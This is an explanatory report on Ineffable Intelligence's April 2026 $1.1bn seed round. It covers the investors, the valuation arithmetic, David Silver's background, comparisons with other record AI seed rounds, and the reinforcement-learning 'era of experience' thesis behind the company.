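# Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1bn seed round

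## Ineffable Intelligence, its founder and the April 2026 round

Ineffable Intelligence is an artificial intelligence company in London. Its founder and chief executive, David Silver, spent more than a decade at the AI research laboratory Google DeepMind, where he led the work on reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error. On 27 April 2026 the company, which was about five months old and had no product to sell, announced that it had raised $1.1bn from investors in a seed round at a valuation of $5.1bn.

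A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. Most raise a few million dollars, enough for a small team to build a first version of a product and test demand for it. The buyers are usually venture capital firms, which invest other people's money in young companies, expecting many to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. A seed round of more than a billion dollars is very unusual by that standard. Cooley, the company's law firm, called it Europe's largest to date in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Quartz attributed that claim to the company, and the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor that took part in the round, repeated it in a press release.

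### The investors

Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners, led the round. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms, which the other investors then accept. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) has the fullest list of investors published on the day of the announcement. It also identifies the partners behind the deal as Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang at Sequoia, and Ravi Mhatre and Raviraj Jain at Lightspeed.

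Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, joined them. So did Google, whose laboratory the founder had just left. Six more investment firms took part: Index Ventures, DST Global, BOND Capital, EQT Ventures, Evantic Capital and Flying Fish Ventures, a Seattle firm that had made the first investment in the company. The British government invested through the British Business Bank, its economic development bank, and the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500m venture fund for British AI companies that it had launched only weeks before.

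Tech.eu also names the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, and a number of "angels", individuals who invest their own money. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues at EQT, includes both the trust and the angels among EQT's fellow shareholders. The British Business Bank's list of co-investors leaves out Wellcome, but that list seems merely incomplete.

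Few of the investors' individual contributions are public. The British Business Bank said it invested $20m. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* says the Sovereign AI Fund is keeping its figure confidential because venture funds do not usually comment on such things. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* reports that Nvidia's venture arm contributed at least $250m, which would be more than a fifth of the round.

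### What the valuation means

Most news reports on the day gave the $5.1bn valuation without saying whether it was pre-money, the value the investors and the company agreed on before the new investment, or post-money, which adds the investment. Cooley, which advised the company on the deal, announced it as the post-money valuation, which should settle the question. The pre-money valuation was therefore $4.0bn, and press reports in February had put it at about that level.

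The difference matters because the post-money figure determines how much of the company the investors got:

share sold = investment ÷ post-money valuation = $1.1bn ÷ $5.1bn ≈ 21.6%

Had $5.1bn been the value before the investment, the same cheque would have bought $1.1bn out of $6.2bn, or 17.7%.

In a round like this, the company usually creates new shares and sells those, while the existing owners keep theirs. If Ineffable had had a million shares before the deal, each would have been worth $4,000 at the pre-money valuation of $4.0bn, and $1.1bn would have bought 275,000 new ones. The new investors would then have held 275,000 of 1,275,000 shares, or 21.6%.

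Everyone who owned shares before the round now owns a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution. Someone with 100,000 of the original million shares would have gone from 10% to about 7.8%. That person is no poorer, at least on paper, because the company now has $1.1bn in the bank and each share is still priced at $4,000.

The real split could differ somewhat from this calculation. Both published figures are round numbers, and startups often create a pool of shares for future employees in the same deal, which further dilutes existing shareholders. Flying Fish and any other earlier investors may also own shares beyond those they bought in April. Still, a bit more than a fifth is a sound estimate of the stake bought for $1.1bn.

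The other $4.0bn of the valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the number of existing shares, not money anyone paid. Because the company has no sales, this figure is based on the opinion of a small number of buyers about its future, which they were willing to back with cash.

### David Silver

That opinion was largely about Silver. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, the firm's explanation of why it invested, calls the deal "the ultimate people bet".

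Silver began studying computer science at Christ's College, Cambridge, in 1994, and got to know Demis Hassabis, who later cofounded DeepMind, at university. He was with DeepMind from its beginnings in 2010, before Google owned it, and rose to lead its reinforcement learning team. Outside the field he is best known for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He is a professor at University College London, a fellow of the Royal Society and a winner of the ACM Prize in Computing. Although he is sceptical of language models, his name is on the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, Google's family of such models.

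Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026), broke the news of David Silver's departure from DeepMind on 30 January 2026, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Silver had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally returned, and DeepMind told its staff in January that he had left. The Next Web dates his departure to late 2025, presumably because of the sabbatical. When Kahn's story came out, Silver's personal web page already gave an Ineffable email address but still described him as leading the team at DeepMind.

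Silver has promised to give away everything he makes from his shares in Ineffable through Founders Pledge, a charity that takes such commitments from entrepreneurs. Tech.eu calls it the largest pledge in the charity's history and expects it to come to several billion dollars. The shares that existed before the round were worth a total of $4.0bn at the April price, and the size of Silver's holding is not public. The gift would reach that amount only if he owned most of those shares or their price rose a good deal, and in either case he would eventually have to find buyers for them.

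### The company before the round

George Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and technology investor who goes by Geordie, set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025, according to filings that Kahn (2026) examined in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. The filings are from Companies House, the British government's register, where every company must name its directors and main owners. Silver became a director on 16 January 2026, after he had officially left DeepMind. A month later Rose was no longer a "person with significant control", the register's term for, roughly, anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes or some other means of directing the company. He remained a director until July, so he was still on the board when the company announced its $1.1bn seed round.

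A company spokesperson told Kahn that Silver does not consider Rose a cofounder. The spokesperson described Rose as a friend of Silver's who helped him get the business running and then became an advisor. Rose's own web page and LinkedIn profile list him as a "founding advisor", which is consistent with that account.

The register does not contradict the spokesperson's account, because it records who filed the forms and held the shares, not whose idea the company was. A friend may have looked after the legal shell while Silver was still formally a DeepMind employee. The dates would fit, but this is a guess, since the spokesperson's account, as Kahn reports it, gives no reason for the arrangement.

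In September 2026 Ineffable confirmed six new "cofounders", all of whom had joined after it was founded. Four were former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* (2026) interprets the title as a form of pay, since a founding credit attracts senior researchers and costs less than cash. That seems right, so being called a "cofounder" at Ineffable doesn't necessarily mean that someone helped found the company.

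### What Ineffable says it will build

The company's plan is best understood in contrast to how most of the industry works. Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by humans. To predict text well, the model has to learn a great deal about grammar, facts and reasoning. The developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Part of this second stage uses reinforcement learning, which in its simplest form involves people giving the model's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

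In reinforcement learning, a system learns without examples of the right answer by acting in an environment and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it has done. For example, a program can learn to make a simulated body walk. At each instant, the program receives the position of the body's limbs and chooses how hard to push each joint, and its reward is the distance the body has moved forward. At first it pushes at random and the body falls over, but some falls carry the body further than others. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the program so that the choices that led to higher total rewards become more likely. Because the total covers the whole attempt, a lunge that gains half a metre and ends face down scores worse than a small step that allows another one. After a very large number of attempts, the body walks.

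Ineffable wants to build an entire mind in a similar way, and calls the intended result a "superlearner". In *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (PR Newswire, 2026), a joint announcement with Google Cloud, the company describes a system that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs. It expects the superlearner to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then go beyond them. It ranks such an achievement with Darwin's. Its stated mission is to make "first contact" with superintelligence, which Kahn defines as AI smarter than any human and potentially smarter than all of humanity.

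Sequoia's partners, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company will use no pre-training, imitation or human data. LLM developers, by contrast, apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already absorbed much of what people have written down. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026), Ineffable also means to put its models into simulations where they can learn from one another, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself.

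The public descriptions give little detail beyond this. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) describes the system acting in "engineering environments" and learning from the resulting signals, and Lightspeed hopes it will prove new theorems. Neither lead investor explains what those environments contain or what would earn the system a reward in them, although in reinforcement learning these two choices determine almost everything a system learns. Both announcements also partly serve to promote an investment the firms had just made, so while they are good evidence of what Silver promised his backers, they are rather weak evidence that it will work. To their credit, Huang and Lin call the bet "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline uncertain.

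The Next Web pointed out that the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap in April. The company still had no product in September.

Ineffable belongs to a small class of companies that the press has started to call "neolabs". Kahn uses the word for AI companies founded in the past couple of years, many of them led by people who made their names at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Examples include Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati cofounded, and Safe Superintelligence, from OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Safe Superintelligence also raised billions of dollars with no product. Investors in a neolab are paying for a research programme and the people who will carry it out, and they accept that any revenue may be years off.

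Almost everything about the round except its size is disputed. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can surpass human knowledge by ignoring it, and whether anyone could keep such a machine safe. People also disagree about whether any company at this stage is worth $5.1bn, what the British state got for its money, and whether a London laboratory with mostly American backers does much for Europe.

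## How the round changed between the first cheque and the close

Ineffable Intelligence raised the $1.1bn over about four months. A small Seattle firm put in the first money around the turn of the year, and in February the press reported a much larger deal. By the announcement on 27 April, the round had a second lead investor and a higher headline valuation, though the higher valuation probably does not mean that the investors paid a higher price.

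### Flying Fish's way in

Flying Fish was an unlikely participant in the round, because it managed less than $250m in all and far larger firms were chasing the deal. In the week of the announcement, its managing director, Frank Chang, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, how the firm got in. In 2020 it had written one of the first cheques for Phaidra, a local AI startup whose founding team included two former DeepMind engineers, Jim Gao and Vedavyas Panneershelvam. That investment introduced Chang and his partners to DeepMind's alumni in London, whom they then met for coffees and dinners there over several years. Chang had heard that founders in an "Ex-DeepMind" WhatsApp group compared their invitations to Flying Fish dinners. This is an investor's account of his own success, though the Phaidra investment is on record.

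Heather Gorham, then a principal at the firm, made the first approach to Silver himself, probably in 2025. Kahn dates it to early 2024, citing GeekWire, and The Next Web gave the same date in September. But GeekWire's article gives no year. It says only that Gorham contacted Silver after he published "The Era of Experience", a paper he wrote with the computer scientist Richard Sutton about the limits of learning from human data. The paper dates from 2025, as The Next Web had itself reported in April, so it can't have prompted an approach in early 2024. Gorham may have written to Silver earlier about something else, but nobody reports that she did.

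The Next Web's September article puts roughly two years between Gorham's approach and the first cheque, but under the corrected, later date the gap was a year at most. Flying Fish had spent much longer than that getting to know the people around Silver.

GeekWire dates the first cheque to four months before the announcement, around late December 2025, when the company was about six weeks old. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a commercial copy of the company's entry in the British register, says it was incorporated on 19 November. Silver did not become a director until 16 January. If "four months" is accurate, Flying Fish invested while George Rose was still running the company on paper. But the phrase is loose, and if the cheque came three weeks later, Silver would already have been a director.

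The size and terms of that cheque are not public. Startups this young often take money before agreeing on a valuation, and promise the investor shares at a price based on the next round. Ineffable may have done the same. Huang and Lin call the April deal the company's "first round", which suggests that Flying Fish had not already bought shares at an agreed valuation. Alternatively, Sequoia may have considered the cheque too small to count.

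By the time the round closed, Gorham had moved from the investor to the company. GeekWire's April story already lists her as part of Ineffable's founding team, based on her LinkedIn profile. The Next Web later wrote that all six "cofounders" arrived in the summer, which must be too late for Gorham.

### The February report

The Financial Times reported on 17 February that Silver was raising about $1bn and that his departure from DeepMind had set off fierce competition among investors. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* summarises that report. Sequoia was leading the round, and Lin and Huang had flown to London to meet Silver. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were in talks to join. Negotiations were continuing, and the terms could change.

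None of this came from the company. *Ex-DeepMind scientist seeks $1bn for ‘superhuman intelligence’ startup* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) describes the newspaper's sources as people with knowledge of the deal. They may well have an interest in how the deal looks, since a report that Sequoia is leading a billion-dollar round tends to push hesitant investors to commit. A leaked figure therefore deserves some caution until the company confirms it, though this one turned out to be fairly accurate.

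In April, Ineffable itself provided the figures, including the $5.1bn valuation, according to Muvija M's report for Reuters. Lightspeed was now leading the round alongside Sequoia, although the February reports had named only Sequoia. Nvidia, Google and the Sovereign AI Fund had also invested. The fund had not yet launched when the Financial Times ran its story.

Microsoft was missing from both Ineffable's named backers and Tech.eu's longer list. Nobody has explained why. Microsoft may have disliked the terms, or it may never have been close to investing, since "in talks" can mean very little. SiliconANGLE's *New AI startup Ineffable Intelligence reportedly raising $1B funding round* (2026) had cited interest from Google and Microsoft as a hint that Ineffable's software would not compete with theirs. Microsoft's absence weakens that inference, which was already weak because a big company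 may just as well buy a stake in a possible rival as a hedge.

### Whether the price rose

Reports in February put Ineffable's valuation at about $4bn, and reports in April put it at $5.1bn. That is an apparent rise of 27.5% in ten weeks, but whether the share price rose depends on whether the February figure included the money the company was about to raise.

Reports from that week vary in precision. The Decoder says the $4bn was the value before the new money came in, and The Next Web's *David Silver is chasing superhuman intelligence with a $1bn seed* (2026) calls it a pre-money valuation. SiliconANGLE wrote that the round "will value" the company at $4bn, and Dharampal-Hornby used much the same words. That sounds more like a post-money figure, but journalists use the phrase for both pre-money and post-money valuations.

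| | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, if $4bn was pre-money | $4.0bn | $1.0bn | $5.0bn | 20.0% |
| February, if $4bn was post-money | $3.0bn | $1.0bn | $4.0bn | 25.0% |
| April, as announced | $4.0bn | $1.1bn | $5.1bn | 21.6% |

If the $4bn was pre-money, the price per share did not change. In the earlier example of a company with a million shares, the investors would have bought 275,000 new shares instead of 250,000, still at $4,000 each. The company would have received another $100m, and the existing owners would have given up another 1.6 percentage points of the company.

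If the $4bn was post-money, the price of the same share rose by a third, from $3,000 to $4,000. Investors who had expected a quarter of the company for $1bn would have paid $1.1bn for just over a fifth. Competition between rival firms can raise the price this way, and the Financial Times did describe a contest. But none of the reports mentions a change of price, and a lead investor would not readily accept one that large.

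The February valuation was very likely pre-money. Both outlets that specify say so. They aren't independent sources, since the outlets were mostly retelling the same newspaper story, but a writer who adds that the value is "before the new money comes in" presumably found that in the original, while a writer in a hurry could easily leave it out. The final pre-money value, going by Cooley's announcement, was also $4.0bn, which would have to be a coincidence if the February number had been post-money.

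The February figure was only approximate. A reporter might write "around $4bn" for anything between $3.75bn and $4.25bn, so the price could have risen or fallen by 6% or 7% without the change showing in the reported figures.

The demand that built up between February and April seems to have made the round slightly larger and the list of investors longer, which would be normal once a lead investor has agreed the price. Any bidding war over Silver probably had most of its effect on the price before the Financial Times heard about the deal.

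### Who paid what

It is much easier to establish who took part than how much each investor paid. Besides the company's announcement, there are statements from the investors' lawyers. Goodwin (2026) advised Flying Fish, Evantic, BOND and other participants it does not name, and Ashurst advised Google. Neither firm mentions an amount.

The British Business Bank, which invested $20m, is the only investor that has disclosed the size of its own contribution. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested at least $250m, which would be about 23% of the round and would have bought 4.9% of the company, but the article gives no source for the figure. Quartz (2026) repeats it but credits The Next Web, so it isn't independent evidence.

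The figure is still plausible. If Sequoia and Lightspeed each put in as much as Nvidia, the three would account for $750m, and the other ten named investors and the angels would account for the remaining $350m. But that would make Nvidia as big an investor as either of the lead firms, and a second source for that would be useful.

Flying Fish's contribution to the April round was the largest cheque in its ten-year history. Chang would not tell GeekWire the amount, but he said much of the money came from a special purpose vehicle, a fund set up to make a single investment. Unlike investors in an ordinary venture fund, who trust the firm to spread their money over many startups, the vehicle's backers chose Ineffable specifically and have no other investments in the fund to offset their losses if it fails.

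The arrangement let Flying Fish, a small firm, write a bigger cheque than its ordinary funds could easily support. Even so, its stake from the April round is unlikely to be large. A $50m cheque, more than a fifth of all the money it managed, would have bought just under 1% of the company. Its stake from the first cheque is additional, and may have been bought at a lower price.

Sequoia, Lightspeed, Google and the remaining private investors have not said how much they invested. If Nvidia put in exactly $250m, about $830m of the round, or three-quarters, has no public breakdown. Without the Nvidia figure, that share rises to more than 98%. This is normal for a private company, but it means outsiders cannot tell how far the round depended on the two lead investors.

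CorpSignals lists new share issues on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May 2026, but not the amounts. Ineffable announced the round on 27 April, between the second and third issues. It may have issued the investors' shares in stages, so the money may not all have arrived by that day. Some of the new shares may also have gone to staff or advisers.

In about May 2026, the same page listed a single controlling owner, an unnamed British resident who had appeared on the register around four months earlier and held at least 75% of the company. The description fits Silver and hardly anyone else. The entry probably shows ownership before the investors received their shares. If so, the round would have reduced the owner's stake from between 75% and 100% to between 59% and 78%.

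Either way, he would have owned at least three-quarters of the shares that existed before the round, worth $3bn or more at the April price. Tech.eu's expectation that his charitable pledge will come to several billion dollars therefore looks reasonable if the price holds. The estimate of his stake could be wrong, because CorpSignals warns that its numbers are rounded and may be inaccurate, and the register's 75% threshold can refer to votes as well as shares.

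### Since the close

By early December 2026, no further fundraising or revaluation of Ineffable was publicly known. Kahn and The Next Web were both still using the April valuation in September. This is not evidence of how the research was going, because a private company's valuation usually stays at the price investors paid in its last round until someone agrees to a new one.

The company does seem to expect to go back to investors. Gorham's LinkedIn profile, which Kahn cites, lists fundraising among her duties.

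## How the round compares with other record seed rounds

Ineffable claims only the European record. Nine months before its round, Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2bn, which Fortune (2025) called the largest seed round in venture capital history. Another American company, Discovery Loop, led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, announced a $1.2bn seed round on 2 December 2026, also surpassing Ineffable's.

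### What counts as a seed round

No official body certifies seed-round records. Commercial databases such as PitchBook, Crunchbase and Dealroom collect announcements, filings and press reports, and use differing rules to assign each round to a stage. Companies can also label their own rounds as they choose.

Carta, whose software many startups use to track who owns their shares, defines "seed" more strictly than most. It reserves the word for rounds in which investors buy shares at an agreed price, and uses "pre-seed" for money raised earlier on contracts that only promise shares later (Walker, 2023, *Pre-Seed Angel Seed SAFEs Why All the Names*).

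Under that rule, the $1.1bn would count as Ineffable's seed round as long as Flying Fish's first cheque, around December 2025, set no price. If Flying Fish did buy shares at an agreed price, a strict reading would make that small deal the seed round and the $1.1bn a Series A, the usual name for the next round. Ineffable would then lose the seed-round record, though nobody seems to have counted it that way.

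A round's size also depends on whether the total includes debt. Tech.eu's *AI funding in 2026* (2026) converts Ineffable's $1.1bn to €936m. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026) lists a bigger deal by another young company, the German energy startup Cloover, at €1,044.5m. But it classes that deal as "early-stage", not seed. Cloover raised only €22m of the total by selling shares and borrowed the rest.

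Seed rounds in 2025 typically raised $2.5m to $5m at a post-money valuation of $20m to $30m, according to LaunchRock's *Seed Round*, which credits Carta and PitchBook for its figures. Ineffable raised at least 220 times as much in its first round. The median European venture deal across all stages was €2.9m in early 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Crowdfund Insider's *European VC Valuations Surge in Early 2026, Driven by Later-Stage Deals* (2026).

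### The largest first rounds

The seed rounds most comparable to Ineffable's went to other new AI companies founded by famous researchers or executives. The table also includes Mistral AI, a Paris-based developer of language models, whose seed round set a record in 2023.

| Company | Date | Country | Amount | Valuation | Share sold | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 2023 | France | €105m | – | – | – |
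| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | US | $2.0bn | $12bn, probably post-money | 16.7% | Andreessen Horowitz |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | France | $1.03bn | about €3bn in February's talks | about 23% if that was pre-money and held | – |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | UK | $1.1bn | $5.1bn post-money | 21.6% | Sequoia, Lightspeed |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | US | $1.2bn | not in the announcement | – | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures |

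Thinking Machines was about five months old when its round closed, the same age as Ineffable in April. It is unclear whether its reported $12bn valuation includes the $2bn investment. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) reports that the company first discussed a $10bn valuation and that the figure then shot up. But if the $10bn excluded the investment and the $12bn included it, the share price didn't change, as it probably didn't at Ineffable between February and April. If the $12bn excluded the investment, the investors got 14.3% of the company and paid a good deal more per share.

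AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, is the Paris company of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. It develops world models, which predict how an environment will change. Pipeline Road's *AI Companies Dominate Largest Seed Rounds in Recent Months* (2026) describes them as learning from real-world sensor data. Dharampal-Hornby reported that in February LeCun was in talks to raise €500m at a €3bn valuation. Rajan and Allaway record that he raised €883.3m, over three-quarters more, with Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota's venture arm among the corporate investors. The valuation may have changed when the round grew so much, so the share of AMI in the table is only a rough guess.

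Discovery Loop aims to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that he founded the company in August with three colleagues, whom BNN Bloomberg (2026) identifies as fellow Google veterans. Its investors include Lightspeed, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and more than 200 individuals, including LeCun. The company had 43 people by December, so it had raised about $28m per person.

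Neither Dean nor the Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg gives a valuation for Discovery Loop, so outsiders can't tell whether its investors paid more or less than Ineffable's. If they bought 15% of the company, it was worth $8bn after the round. If they bought 25%, it was worth $4.8bn, so its valuation may have been lower than Ineffable's even though it raised more.

The table leaves out Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, although it belongs in this group of companies. The Next Web reports that it raised $3bn and that its valuation reached $32bn by April 2025. Those figures include money raised after its first round, when investors already valued it more highly, so using them would make Ineffable's terms look much more modest than they were.

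### The record before Ineffable

AMI Labs very probably held the European record when Ineffable announced its round. In mid-February, Dharampal-Hornby wrote that a $1bn raise by Silver could be Europe's biggest seed round ever, which implies that no European seed round had yet reached that amount. PitchBook dates the close of AMI's $1.03bn round to 19 March, so AMI would have held the record for less than six weeks before Ineffable announced its $1.1bn round on 27 April.

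Ineffable's round was about $70m, or 7%, larger than AMI's. The gap is just under 6% in euros (€936m against €885m, according to Tech.eu) because the exchange rate moved a little between the two rounds. Even $1.05bn, the lowest amount that rounds to $1.1bn, is more than AMI raised.

If Silver had raised only the $1bn that the press reported in February, though, AMI would have kept the record. There is no evidence that anyone added the extra $100m for that reason, and a company with large computing bills has other uses for the money.

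Some coverage made the jump look much larger. On the day of Ineffable's announcement, The Next Web still said LeCun was raising about €500m, although his round had closed more than a month earlier at well over that amount. Readers would have concluded that Silver had raised nearly twice as much as his closest European rival.

### Challengers since April

No European seed round seems to have been larger than Ineffable's as of early December 2026. Tech.eu's list of the ten largest share sales by European AI companies, which runs to 18 November, includes only two seed rounds, Ineffable's and AMI's. The smallest deal on the list is €423m, so a seed round larger than Ineffable's would have appeared there. The list covers only AI companies, but a billion-dollar seed round in another field would probably have been widely reported.

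Sources also differ on how to label the €555m round that Recursive Superintelligence, a London lab in Tech.eu's top ten, raised in May. Tech.eu files it under "other", while Startup Kit Arabic's *Europe Posted Its Strongest Venture Funding Quarter In 4 Years*, which uses Crunchbase's data, puts it among the Series A and B rounds. The label doesn't affect the record, because Recursive raised well under two-thirds of Ineffable's amount.

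The most likely challenger was Emulate. Three researchers from DeepMind's world-model team founded it in Britain in August 2026. One of them, Jack Parker-Holder, was a principal researcher on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments from a text prompt. On 17 September, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) summarised Financial Times and Bloomberg reports that Emulate was in advanced talks to raise up to $700m, with Index Ventures and Lightspeed, both investors in Ineffable, leading the round.

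Even if Emulate had raised the full $700m, its round would have been only 64% the size of Ineffable's. The pre-money valuations were closer. Ineffable's was $4.0bn in April, and Emulate, which was about a month old, would have been valued at $3.7bn according to the Financial Times or $3bn according to Bloomberg. Investors would have received 15.9% of Emulate at the higher valuation and 18.9% at the lower.

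The terms were not final in September, and no report of a completed round had appeared by early December. Emulate is also missing from the top ten in Tech.eu's list, where $700m, or roughly €600m, would have put it. The talks may have dragged on or failed, or Emulate may have settled for less. It could also have closed the round without announcing it, as startups sometimes do.

### What the comparison shows

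Record seed rounds have grown much larger since 2015. The largest seed deal that year was $50m, according to PitchBook figures reported by Fortune (2025). Sacra's *Investors Underwrite Frontier AI Teams* notes that Mistral's €105m was a record in 2023. Less than three years later, Ineffable raised almost nine times as much.

Large seed rounds have become more common. In an analysis published before the end of 2026, Crunchbase counted 27 seed rounds of more than $100m worldwide since the start of 2025. Most were far smaller than Ineffable's, and billion-dollar seed rounds are rare even in the AI boom. Pipeline Road reported that Unconventional AI, a San Francisco chip designer, raised $475m in December 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Merge Labs, Sam Altman's brain-computer interface company, raised $252m.

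The percentage of the company that investors receive, by contrast, has hardly changed. A startup that raises $5m at a post-money valuation of $30m, the top of LaunchRock's typical range, sells 16.7% of itself. Thinking Machines sold the same percentage for $2bn, if its $12bn valuation was post-money. Ineffable sold 21.6% for $1.1bn.

In Carta's *Seed funding*, a guide for founders, Peter Walker argues that a valuation often just follows from how much cash a company raises and what share it gives up. A founder who needs $1.1bn and will part with about a fifth of the company has to ask for a valuation of about $5bn. If Ineffable had been valued at $20m before the round, as an ordinary seed company might be, investors putting in $1.1bn would have owned 98% of it, and Silver would have had little reason to stay.

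The $5.1bn valuation partly reflects the cost of the research plan, so it isn't an independent estimate of what Silver's ideas are worth. The investors still had to believe that a fifth of the company could one day return more than the $1.1bn they put in. Whether that was sensible depends on the business and can't be judged from other companies' rounds.

Thinking Machines raised less than twice as much as Ineffable at a pre-money valuation two and a half times as high, assuming that $12bn was its post-money valuation. Had Silver raised the same $1.1bn by selling 16.7% of his company, the share Thinking Machines sold, its post-money valuation would have been $6.6bn. He got a lower price than Murati, perhaps because his approach is further from anything that sells today, or because he cared more about who invested than about a higher valuation.

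These prices are not independent, however. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines, AMI and Ineffable. Lightspeed backed both Ineffable and Discovery Loop, and was in talks to lead Emulate's round. Investors and founders also read about each other's deals, and a founder from a famous laboratory can cite the last one when naming a price. Similar valuations may therefore only mean that the same few investors are using the same reference points. The sample is also skewed towards success, because founders who try to raise a billion dollars and fail rarely announce it.

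Two rounds with the same valuation can also give investors different terms. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which in most deals entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything from a sale of the company. If Ineffable's investors have that right and the company is sold for $1.1bn, they could take the entire amount, whereas a payout proportional to their 21.6% stake would be only about $240m. Investors with that protection can accept a higher valuation because they lose less if it proves too high. Ineffable has not published the rights attached to its shares, so it is unknown how much of the $5.1bn valuation reflects such protection.

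## The case for an AI that learns without human data

The investors backed an argument that Silver had published a year earlier. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) claim that most recent progress in AI has come from human writing and judgments, and that this source cannot take AI much further. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped found modern reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised Silver's doctorate. Their essay contains no new experiments and bases its case on earlier results, many of them Silver's own.

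### Why human data might not be enough

Part of the argument is that useful human data is running out. More text improves a language model only if it contains something the model has not already learned. In April 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that developers had used, or would soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong system, and that progress from imitation alone was slowing. Language models have kept improving since then, but developers also train them with reinforcement learning, so their improvement doesn't settle whether progress from imitation alone had slowed.

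The deeper claim is that the text can't contain what humans have yet to discover, such as the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. When Ineffable and Nvidia announced a joint engineering project in May 2026, Silver said that researchers had "largely solved the easier problem of AI", which is to build systems that know what humans know. The harder problem is to build systems that discover things for themselves. Lightspeed similarly distinguishes distilling knowledge from generating it. Index Ventures makes the strongest claim, summing up the company's thesis as "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself".

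People who learned nearly everything from other people add to human knowledge all the time, so learning from humans doesn't by itself rule out new discoveries. Silver and Sutton argue more narrowly that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because a system that copies human reasoning also copies its mistakes. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the action of spirits. People got past such explanations by testing them against the world, and a system with no way to run tests would remain "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

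Human judgement can limit a system in the same way. When people rate a language model's answers, they cannot reward a good strategy that looks bad to them. The investors' favourite example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and AlphaGo's own network gave such a move a probability of about one in ten thousand. Go experts rating each of AlphaGo's moves would probably have trained it not to play Move 37.

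Silver and Sutton therefore want training data that improves as the learner does. A system that acts and learns from the results produces new data at whatever level it has reached. They argue that a fixed method of generating artificial data is inadequate because a strong system soon outgrows it.

### What learning from experience would involve

The essay describes four differences between such a system and a chatbot. One is that the system would have a single long stream of experience, while a chatbot has many short conversations and carries little over from one to the next. For example, a health assistant connected to someone's wearable devices could follow that person for months, learn which advice worked, and accept a bad week if it led to better health over the year.

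It would also act directly on its environment, whereas early language models could only exchange text with a user. Silver and Sutton's examples include running code, operating a telescope and controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. The essay calls such rewards "grounded". A person can provide a grounded reward for a cake recipe by eating the cake and reporting that it was good, whereas an expert who rates the recipe after only reading it is making a prediction. Exam results, resting heart rate and the strength of a new material could also be used as grounded rewards. If a user asked for help with fitness, a second neural network would combine signals such as sleep and heart rate into one reward, and the user's feedback would correct it over time. Choosing signals that accurately represent what people want is also a hard problem.

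Finally, the system would not have to reason in human language. Silver and Sutton think words are very unlikely to be the most efficient way to think, and they expect a system to find better ways by trial and error. The system could also learn a world model and use it to compare plans before trying any.

### The mathematics of reward

In the earlier example of a simulated body learning to walk, the state is the position of the limbs, and an action is a choice of how hard to push the joints. The policy, the rule that picks the actions, is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training consists of changing the policy.

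The goal is the largest total reward over time. Researchers commonly give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the system can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. The later reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 now, so the system should wait. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.5, so the system should take the 1. Since the environment may be partly random, the system maximises the total it can expect on average.

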